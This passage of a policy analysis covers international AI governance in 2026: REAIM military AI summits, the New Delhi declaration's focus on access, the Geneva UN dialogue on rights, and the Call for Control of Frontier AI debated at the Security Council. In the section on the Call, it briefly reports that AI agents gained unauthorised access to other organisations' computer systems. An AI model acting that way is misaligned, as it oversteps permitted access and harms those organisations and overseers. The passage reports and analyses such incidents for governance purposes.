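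The conference gave its experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. In Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year.

These talks also leave out systems that recommend targets for an officer to approve, because such systems are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition, even if the officer approves nearly every target. REAIM covers them, and this wider scope is the best reason to have it alongside the treaty talks.

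### The case for including military use

Armies and civilians can use the same models. The signatories at The Hague acknowledged that AI development takes place "primarily in the civil domain", so the companies that attend general summits make much of the technology that defence ministries adapt. Under a declaration restricted to civil uses, a developer could keep every promise about its public model and still sell an army a version with fewer safeguards.

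Discussions of military and civilian AI already overlap. The A Coruña signatories listed loss of control among the risks of military AI, a concern the Bletchley signatories share. At a military meeting in Geneva, China accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, which is a matter of civilian regulation.

Advocates of inclusion can also argue that military rivalry rushes civilian AI development. If officials think they could lose a war by adopting AI late, they have a motive to hurry their country's developers and resist rules that would slow those developers down. The Hague text is good evidence that governments feel this pressure in their armed forces, but not that it has shortened any company's safety testing. Commercial competition alone could produce the same haste.

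### The case for keeping it separate

International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and many states review new weapons for compliance before they use them. A summit on consumer products and jobs has no comparable body of law to build on. Most governments at the November conference argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. They may well be right, but specialists in those laws are best placed to find the gaps.

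Negotiations on military AI also need different people. The A Coruña recommendations cover rules of engagement, digital forensics and reviews after an operation. Officials from a science or digital ministry would struggle to negotiate these in the few weeks that general declarations usually get.

The greatest fear about including military AI is that it would block agreement on everything else, and this fear has some basis. In 2026, the UN Disarmament Commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods, because the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies. In February of that year, the United States and China both endorsed the general summit declaration in New Delhi but declined the military one in A Coruña. However, the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments, so they may have endorsed it as much for its vagueness as for its subject.

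UN votes, however, show that most governments will support a text on military AI, and that a text can exclude military uses and still divide them. The 2025 resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The two texts asked for different things, so the totals don't directly measure each subject's popularity. Resistance to texts on military AI comes mainly from a few powerful states.

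### What the REAIM record supports

The record supports negotiating detailed military rules separately. Three summits produced provisions on nuclear control, legal review and training that would not have fitted into a general declaration of about 1,000 words. From 2024 the sponsors also took the subject to the UN, where nearly every government could take part.

Holding separate summits on military AI has not kept the major powers involved, however. About three-quarters of the states that attended the Hague summit endorsed its text, compared with just over half in A Coruña. The United States and China both supported the Hague text, but neither supported the one from A Coruña. Some of that loss of support reflects wider American hostility to international AI governance, since the United States had also refused to sign the Paris statement, which did not cover military AI. Kenya will host the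 next summit in Nairobi on 7–8 April 2027, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026).

Signatories of general declarations could still acknowledge in one sentence that armed forces use the same models, and refer the detailed rules to REAIM and the UN. They could also repeat the American and Chinese affirmation of November 2024 on nuclear weapons, which would create no new obligation for either country. The United States might refuse to sign even that, because the affirmation was made under the Biden administration, and its successor has been much less willing to endorse international texts on AI.

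## New Delhi, 2026: access and development as the main subject

India held the fourth general summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Its declaration is about 900 words long and deals mainly with how more countries can obtain and use AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment describe a gradual shift across the summits, from existential risk at Bletchley to AI's "real-world impact" in New Delhi. The United States and Britain signed the declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris.

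### What the seven pillars contain

The declaration has a preamble, a passage on each of India's seven pillars, and a short conclusion. In each passage the signatories say why the subject matters and then acknowledge one or more voluntary charters, platforms or guides. The table gives approximate word counts for the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

| Pillar | Words | What the signatories acknowledge |
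|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | 105 | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | 102 | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Human capital | 91 | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | 91 | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |
| Science | 88 | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
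| Economic growth and social good | 79 | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |
| Access for social empowerment | 72 | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |

The pillars on AI resources, growth, science, social empowerment and skills make up 69% of these words. Security and trust make up 16%, and energy and resilience 14%. Even the energy passage is partly about access. The signatories acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but respond by encouraging efficient systems and adding that affordable ones "may expand access to AI". They do not mention climate change or ask anyone to publish a data centre's electricity use. The declaration discusses jobs only in terms of training people for an AI economy.

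The passage on security is the second longest of the seven, and longer than the one on trust and safety in the Paris statement, but its content is weak. The signatories recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation", without saying what the systems should be secure against. A reader could take the passage to be about hackers who attack AI systems, criminals who use them, or both. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety", "rights", "privacy", "bias", "surveillance", "accountability" or "governance".

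All of this was already in the version that EU governments received on 10 February, which the Council of the European Union labelled "revised". Between then and the summit, the drafters corrected a few language errors, such as "we will work to fostering", and changed one American spelling to a British one. They also removed a blank space for the number of countries and extended the heading of the list of endorsers to cover international organisations. None of these changes affected which subjects the declaration covered. Any bargaining that shaped the subjects must therefore have taken place before 10 February, and any government that asked for a new subject after that date did not get it.

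### How many governments endorsed it

The number of endorsements given in news reports ranged from 86 to 91, mainly because governments kept joining and some reports counted organisations as countries. The EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, endorsed the declaration. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the first breakdown as 86 countries and two organisations, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave the total as 88 countries.

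| Date in 2026 | Countries | Total with the EU and IFAD | New endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 88 | – |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 87 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| By 31 May | 90 | 92 | Colombia |

The second row comes from an undated list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which includes Bangladesh but not the two Central American countries. The third comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave "89 countries and the EU", which matches the third row except that it omits IFAD. The foreign ministry has the fullest official list, which had 90 countries and the two organisations at the end of May.

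The list is less representative of poorer countries than its length suggests. It includes all 27 EU members but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. South Africa and Pakistan are missing, as are Nigeria and Türkiye, which both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Pakistan's absence may have more to do with its relations with India than with the text.

### Why Washington signed

The best evidence for why the United States signed the New Delhi declaration is its text, which contains nothing for an administration opposed to regulation and global governance to refuse. Anonymous sources had blamed the American refusal to sign in Paris on the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" and on language about multilateralism. The New Delhi declaration contains neither word and does not mention the UN or any other international body. Its signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty" and national laws,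 and they praise companies' voluntary measures.

India made substantial cuts to its text, so its success does not show that France could have won American support with light editing. The Paris signatories had backed a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, and France would have had to give up those parts of its text as well.

The access agenda also suited American business. Vance had said in Paris that he wanted other countries to choose the United States as their partner in AI. A declaration in favour of the "wide-scale diffusion" of AI helps create customers for American companies, although it may help their Chinese competitors too.

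Washington also had diplomatic reasons to support its host. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductors and advanced manufacturing that aims to counter Chinese AI efforts. According to Fortune (2026), this was a sign of much warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. China also signed, so the wording cannot have favoured either side very much.

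Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position in Paris, where it complained that the statement had too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration has even less on both. This makes it more likely that the American position influenced the British one in 2025, although Britain could also have lowered its standards in 2026 to maintain good relations with India.

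### The case for putting access first

Vaishnaw presented India's approach to AI as one of democratisation, scale and sovereignty, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). He told reporters that the world had accepted the aim of sharing AI resources so that the technology can "reach everyone in society", as quoted in Millennium Post's *AI for All*. India also had its own interests, since it has AI developers to promote and the summit brought major investment commitments.

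The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, set out the argument more fully five months later in a joint statement with China. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and argued that it could improve schools, clinics and harvests, but only in countries with the infrastructure, money and trained people to use it. The UN's new scientific panel had just reported that computing power, data, models and expertise were highly concentrated. Without investment elsewhere, AI would tend to widen existing inequalities. The group expected the next divide to be about who can shape the technology, including by developing it, governing it and adapting it to local conditions.

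Exclusion from AI can leave people worse off. An exporter may lose orders to foreign competitors that use better software. A ministry that runs its services on a foreign model has to accept the owner's prices and conditions, and may have no substitute if the owner withdraws the model. Exclusion is less clearly a harm when a farmer never receives an AI crop adviser, because he has lost nothing he had before, unlike a man who loses his freedom when the police arrest him over a false facial match.

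The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that its members could become dependent on outside systems, including ones trained on their own national data. Two coalitions of campaigners from the global South took a harsher view, writing that AI's present course had consolidated "the neocolonial structures of development". They said that a few American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

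The case for focusing on access and development also rests on what a declaration offers its signatories. When a declaration is about testing the most capable models, governments without a frontier developer are endorsing rules for companies in California or Hangzhou and get little in return. A finance minister in such a country can use access to computing power or training. Calls for access also come from richer countries. In September 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that nobody would be "excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

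Governments seem to care about access more than other participants do. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups favoured safety, according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). Participants chose whether to write in, so this was not a representative poll. Still, the submissions suggest that a declaration negotiated only by governments will lean further towards access than one that campaigners or researchers help to write.

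The New Delhi declaration provides little of what these arguments support. The Group of 77 wants technology transfer, fair access to data, and financing as an "integral component" of AI governance. It would judge success by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology. The New Delhi signatories pledged no money or computing power. They only "take note" of the charter on access, so a country with idle processors has no duty to share them. The charter and the platforms may still prove useful, depending on what members later contribute.

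### The company commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

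The companies made two commitments. The first is to share "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, which governments can use for policy on jobs and skills, according to Daily Excelsior. The second is to evaluate their systems in more languages and cultural settings, as Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports.

Both address real gaps. Economists who study AI and employment often have to guess which tasks people hand over to it, and the developers have the best records. Usage data would show that workers in an occupation had begun to use a chatbot, but not whether any had lost their jobs. The companies will presumably decide how to group and release the figures, so outsiders will have trouble checking them.

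The promise on languages is the more direct response to India's agenda. A system that performs well in English may give poor medical advice in Assamese or Swahili, and its safeguards may be weaker in those languages. Testing would reveal such failures before a health ministry relied on the system. The promise is also one of the few measures from New Delhi that serve both access and safety.

The two New Delhi commitments do not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so Fortune's description of them as safety commitments is generous. The earlier Seoul commitments did deal with severe risks. All five American companies had already signed those, and the New Delhi promises added to them.

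### The criticism that severe risks are missing

Safety campaigners had complained in Paris that the signatories ignored the dangers named at Bletchley. The complaint applies even more to New Delhi. Unlike the Paris signatories, those in New Delhi did not refer to the earlier summits or the companies' commitments. They also did not mention the second International AI Safety Report, which came out the same month. The closest they came to naming a danger was to say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Neither of the two general summits held in the 21 months since the Seoul ministers' statement had produced a declaration that named a severe risk.

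Two arguments in defence of the text have some merit, but neither explains why the signatories could not include even one sentence on weapons or cyberattacks. The first is that safety work is done elsewhere, including at national institutes and under the companies' own frameworks. The second is that the Trusted AI Commons could give more practical help than another expression of concern, because a government with no testing institute could use the Commons' tools and benchmarks to check a model before buying it.

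Countries without frontier developers would still suffer if severe risks materialized, so their lack of power over those risks is a weak reason to make a summit for them about something else. Pathogens cross borders, and a hospital in a poor country may be easier to attack than one in a rich country. Because these countries can't control the developers themselves, they have a reason to want other governments to do so.

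Developing countries can support both access and safety. Jahangir and Hendrix report that at the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI, but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan was concerned that rich countries could use safety as a reason to keep the technology to themselves. A declaration could address this concern by pairing limits on dangerous capabilities with a promise of access to safe systems.

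### The criticism that rights are missing

The declaration is equally open to criticism over present harms. The signatories do not mention government surveillance through facial recognition, or people wrongly refused benefits by faulty systems. The Bletchley signatories had at least named bias and privacy. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, complained more generally that digital harms, inclusion and human rights "have featured less" in AI summits and UN processes, in the description of its session on ITU's *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights* (2026). New Delhi is a partial exception on inclusion, but the clearest example of the neglect of rights.

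China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia all endorsed the declaration, and some of them would probably have rejected a clause against arbitrary surveillance. India may have left the clause out because it considered their participation more valuable. But more signatures do not help a journalist whose government uses AI to track her.

The Group of 77 offers a better reply. It accepts that transparency, accountability, human oversight and "safeguards against bias and discrimination" are essential, but argues that countries need practical support to put them into effect. A regulator with no engineers cannot find out why a welfare system rejects certain claimants, so training and equipment can protect people's rights as well as their incomes. But the same training and equipment can improve a police force's surveillance. Governments that provide them need to state limits on their use, which the New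 Delhi signatories did not do.

Democracies endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though it lacked such limits. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, listed 41 members in its April 2026 fact sheet (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Of these, 34 endorsed the declaration, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan.

### The rights demand returns in Geneva

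Five months later these governments had another chance, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly had set up the Dialogue as an annual meeting for all member states, companies, researchers and campaigners. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The EU noted that all UN members had not met specifically to discuss AI governance before, in a statement published in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

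Rights groups had prepared for the July meeting. The Global Network Initiative (2026), which works with companies and campaigners on free expression and privacy, describes discussions about participation during the New Delhi summit and later in Geneva. In March the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026) asked the organisers for a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality. The July programme included a session on human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office opened it before "a pretty full room", according to the United Nations transcript.

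On the first day Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired that year. The United States was not a member. Rösti said that people should be at the centre of AI governance and that AI should be firmly anchored in human rights. He said governments should recognise three threats: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also asked the UN to set an example in its own practices, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

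The coalition's advisers published a longer statement for the same meeting. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that current and former members of the coalition's Advisory Network endorsed it, so it is not an agreement among the coalition's 41 governments. The advisers wrote that AI was already being used "to suppress dissent" and to deepen inequality. They called on states not to use it for censorship or unlawful surveillance, or to target journalists and human rights defenders. They also wanted human rights impact assessments, independent scrutiny and a way for people to seek redress, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026). Outsiders could check these measures, so the advisers' text is far more demanding than Rösti's speech. On access, the advisers asked for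 more investment in capacity-building and for scientific cooperation among developing countries.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three legal scholars compared the national statements, found that human rights divided governments at the meeting, which is a reason a host might avoid the subject. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights.

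These omissions are weaker evidence of opposition than they appear. Japan belongs to the coalition Rösti spoke for. Uruguay's delegation, which read out the Group of 77's statement, asked for human rights in its own, so the group probably left them out as a compromise among its many members. The group also named bias and discrimination, which the New Delhi signatories had not. A later drafter might win more support by naming such harms one by one than by insisting on the general phrase.

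The three scholars thought that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that "could actually deliver some commitments", because it fits the UN's work on development. That supports India's choice of subject. Rights can still have a place beside it, since the co-chairs' summary lists the protection of human rights and children among the Dialogue's recurring themes, along with the gap in access between countries.

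The demand for rights then moved to the UN Human Rights Council, which has a clearer mandate. In October the Council warned of the threats posed by AI systems in its first resolution on the subject, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026). The next general summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). As host, Switzerland could sponsor wording on rights, which had no sponsor in New Delhi. But Swiss ambitions have limits. Two days after his speech for the coalition, Rösti said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

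## The United Nations, September 2026: loss of control and artificial general intelligence

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The call came from a smaller group of governments than had signed the New Delhi summit declaration seven months earlier. It is mostly about risk, a word that does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements to the Assembly, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years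 earlier.

### The Call and its three demands

Five days before the launch, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre compared AI developers with arms makers. He argued that governments would have intervened if the heads of three military companies had said they were losing control of their products.

The Call is about 240 words long. It starts with AI's benefits, then warns that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks to safety and security. It gives two reasons for acting now. Over the summer, leading companies' AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Scientists and executives were also warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The Call then states its principle: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

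The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland ends with three demands, each for a different audience.

| Audience | Demand | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation | Who would make the testing mandatory |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared incident reports, and access to expertise for countries in all regions | Who would write the standards and pay for the expertise |
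| UN member states | "Explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Which thresholds, who would measure them, and what states would do when they met |

The first demand has two weaknesses. The signatories want mandatory testing, but they address the demand to companies, which cannot bind their competitors, and do not ask any legislature to pass a law. They also want the testing done before release, but several of the incidents they cite from the summer began in companies' own tests, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

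The third demand is the most ambitious, although agreeing to "explore" commits nobody to create anything. It revives the idea of common thresholds, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by early 2025 but never did. The signatories want states to meet once a model has crossed a threshold. A meeting at that point could affect whether the developer releases the model or builds a stronger one, but the capability would already exist.

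The signatories also try to address the suspicion that rich countries use safety as a reason to keep AI to themselves. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they offer poorer countries expertise and trusted evaluation, not computing power or the models.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed the Call at its launch. Eleven of these countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 20 is in Latin America. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, although the list includes only eight of the EU's 27 member states. The Call attracted South Africa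 and Türkiye, which had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a text about access.

Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, including von der Leyen and both the president and the prime minister of Finland (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Call remains open to other leaders.

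The United States, China, France, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that a missing signature does not prove opposition, and that the French minister for AI had not commented. President Macron called for stronger controls on AI at the UN that week and France published its Paris Call in November, so France probably did not object to the subject and may have preferred a text of its own.

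Britain later moved closer to the initiative. On 12 November it agreed with Norway to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By the end of that month its prime minister was asking other countries to accept almost the same principle of human control.

### What the Security Council heard

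France held the Council's presidency in September, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting on the 23rd. France argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international security. This was a marked change from February 2025, when the organiser of the Paris summit had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

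Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design and for governments to license frontier AI. Bengio said the AI companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He said "the race is not a law of nature", rejecting the companies' claim that competition gave them no choice.

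OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards to measure what models can do and assess their risks. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

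Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed that states make narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed that they build systems for assessing frontier models and verifying one another's commitments, and agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control. Like Bengio and Altman, he wanted governments to learn of serious incidents quickly.

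The two executives and Bengio agreed on much of the diagnosis, but a licence would let a government decide whether a model is built or released, while common standards could leave that decision to the company. Altman and Amodei said they would slow down if they saw a threat, yet both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases do not prove that either company broke its word, because each decides for itself what counts as a threat.

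The fourth speaker was Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and had been a victim of one of the summer's incidents. He told the Council that the biggest danger was instead "asymmetry" in who has powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI as the solution.

Britain backed global standards at the meeting, according to *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026). *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reported that China called for shared global governance and the United States rejected international controls.

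### Washington's objection to global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had made the same objection there a year earlier, and the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed that speech as a refusal to let the UN dictate American policy. The day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. He said America was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

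The administration has also offered an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which it unveiled in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said there that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted free-market economies to form partnerships and contribute to new technology.

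The American objection is serious. Many of the leading developers are American, so an international body would regulate American companies more than most. Many of the governments running it would have no comparable industry to lose. American voters could not remove its officials, and a slowdown would hurt the leading country more than the countries behind it.

The worry about China applies mainly to a slowdown that nobody can verify. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, signed an open letter about the automation of AI development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The institution in the Call's third demand would handle verification, among other tasks, so in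 rejecting it Washington also rejects a possible safeguard against Chinese cheating. That safeguard would work only if inspectors could reliably tell what a data centre is training, which is much harder than counting missiles.

The United States rejects an international body with authority over American companies, but it does not oppose all control of AI. Fortune reported that in June and July the administration restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, and that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. The United States also made a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents.

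China takes the opposite position in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's attitude. In November China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the "main channel" for governing technology. He also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The warning looks like a criticism of American export controls on chips.

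China gives up little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is certain to refuse it. A better test of its commitment would be whether it lets outsiders examine its own developers' models. China could have signed the Call, which proposed to UN members an institution with powers of verification, but it did not. Its reasons are unknown.

### Which official texts use the words

Many speakers in New York were worried about AI that could outperform people and escape their control. People usually call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, if it is well beyond human experts, superintelligence. Government texts rarely contain either term.

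| Text | AGI or superintelligence | Wording on advanced AI and control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Neither | "Frontier AI"; "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Neither | Evasion of human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Neither | None |
| A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026 | Both | Loss of control |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Neither | None |
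| Call for Control, September 2026 | Neither | "Frontier AI models"; "human direction, oversight and control" |

The exception is the A Coruña text on military AI, whose signatories did not define the terms or promise any action on either technology.

Politicians use bolder language when they speak only for themselves. In the Security Council's September 2025 debate, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said the world was about to be flooded with "super-powerful AI", according to the United Nations. A year later the Secretary-General, António Guterres, named "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats. Neither phrase has a technical meaning, so speakers can use them to convey alarm without saying which systems they mean.

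### The case for naming them

"Frontier" is a relative term, so there will always be frontier AI, however strong or weak the models are. Governments can agree to study or test it, but the word does not help them say where development should stop. People who want a limit need a name for what lies beyond it. In October 2025 computer scientists, religious leaders, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon signed a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the technology would be safe. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* describes the statement as aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta.

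Developers already use these terms for their own goals. OpenAI's charter commits the company to making AGI benefit humanity, and in 2025 Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs. Governments that avoid the terms discuss the companies' plans more vaguely than the companies do. A company's stated ambition is weak evidence that it will succeed, because ambition also attracts investors and staff. But it gives a government good reason to ask how the company would keep control if it succeeded.

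Loss of control also began to seem a nearer risk during 2026. In February the International AI Safety Report still treated it as a problem for later models. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. After talks with Britain's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, he thought the world could be approaching a point where AI development involved "little or no human at all", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He gave no date, but this was still a change from 2023, when Sunak had described loss of control as very unlikely.

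Having little warning matters because international institutions take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its founding statute came into force in July 1957. The Bletchley signatories agreed to cooperate on frontier risks in 2023, and almost three years later the signatories of the Call were still asking states to explore creating an institution. If developers could build AGI within a few years, governments that wait for proof before negotiating will probably finish too late.

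The lead-time argument is a stronger reason to prepare early than to use any particular term. The Call proposed an institution, verification and thresholds without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. Naming either would add most if governments wanted to prohibit something, and no general summit declaration has come close to doing so.

### The problem of definition

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers only work that employers would pay for. Other definitions require AI to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including ones with no market value. CBS News described superintelligence as AI designed to surpass humans at "many tasks", which the best models of 2026 could already do.

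These differences matter little when governments only express concern. The A Coruña signatories left both words undefined, which caused no obvious difficulty because nothing in the text depended on their definitions.

A poor definition of AGI could defeat the purpose of a prohibition, or of a threshold that obliges states to meet. If AGI has to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a company could deny that its model qualifies by pointing to a few tasks it does badly. A model could also be dangerous without being general. Most definitions of AGI would exclude a model that is excellent at hacking and AI research but poor at everything else, yet governments might have more reason to discuss that model than any other.

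Specific capabilities are easier to turn into rules. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself compares the pace of progress with the pace in 2024. A government could adapt that measure without defining intelligence, but it would need access to the company's internal records. This is one reason the Call's demand for "sufficient access" for evaluators may matter more than its choice of term.

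### Forecasts and their sceptics

A declaration that names AGI might also commit governments to a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a careful sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for policy, and think people can keep AI under control largely with familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and computer security. They also fear that policies designed to stop superintelligence would concentrate power.

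The events of 2026 weaken parts of this argument and support others. Slow adoption offers little protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. If AI starts to do most of the research inside one company, slow adoption by hospitals and ministries will not slow that research, although a shortage of computing power might. But the summer's incidents were also failures of security and monitoring, which companies can reduce with the ordinary measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, whether or not AGI is near.

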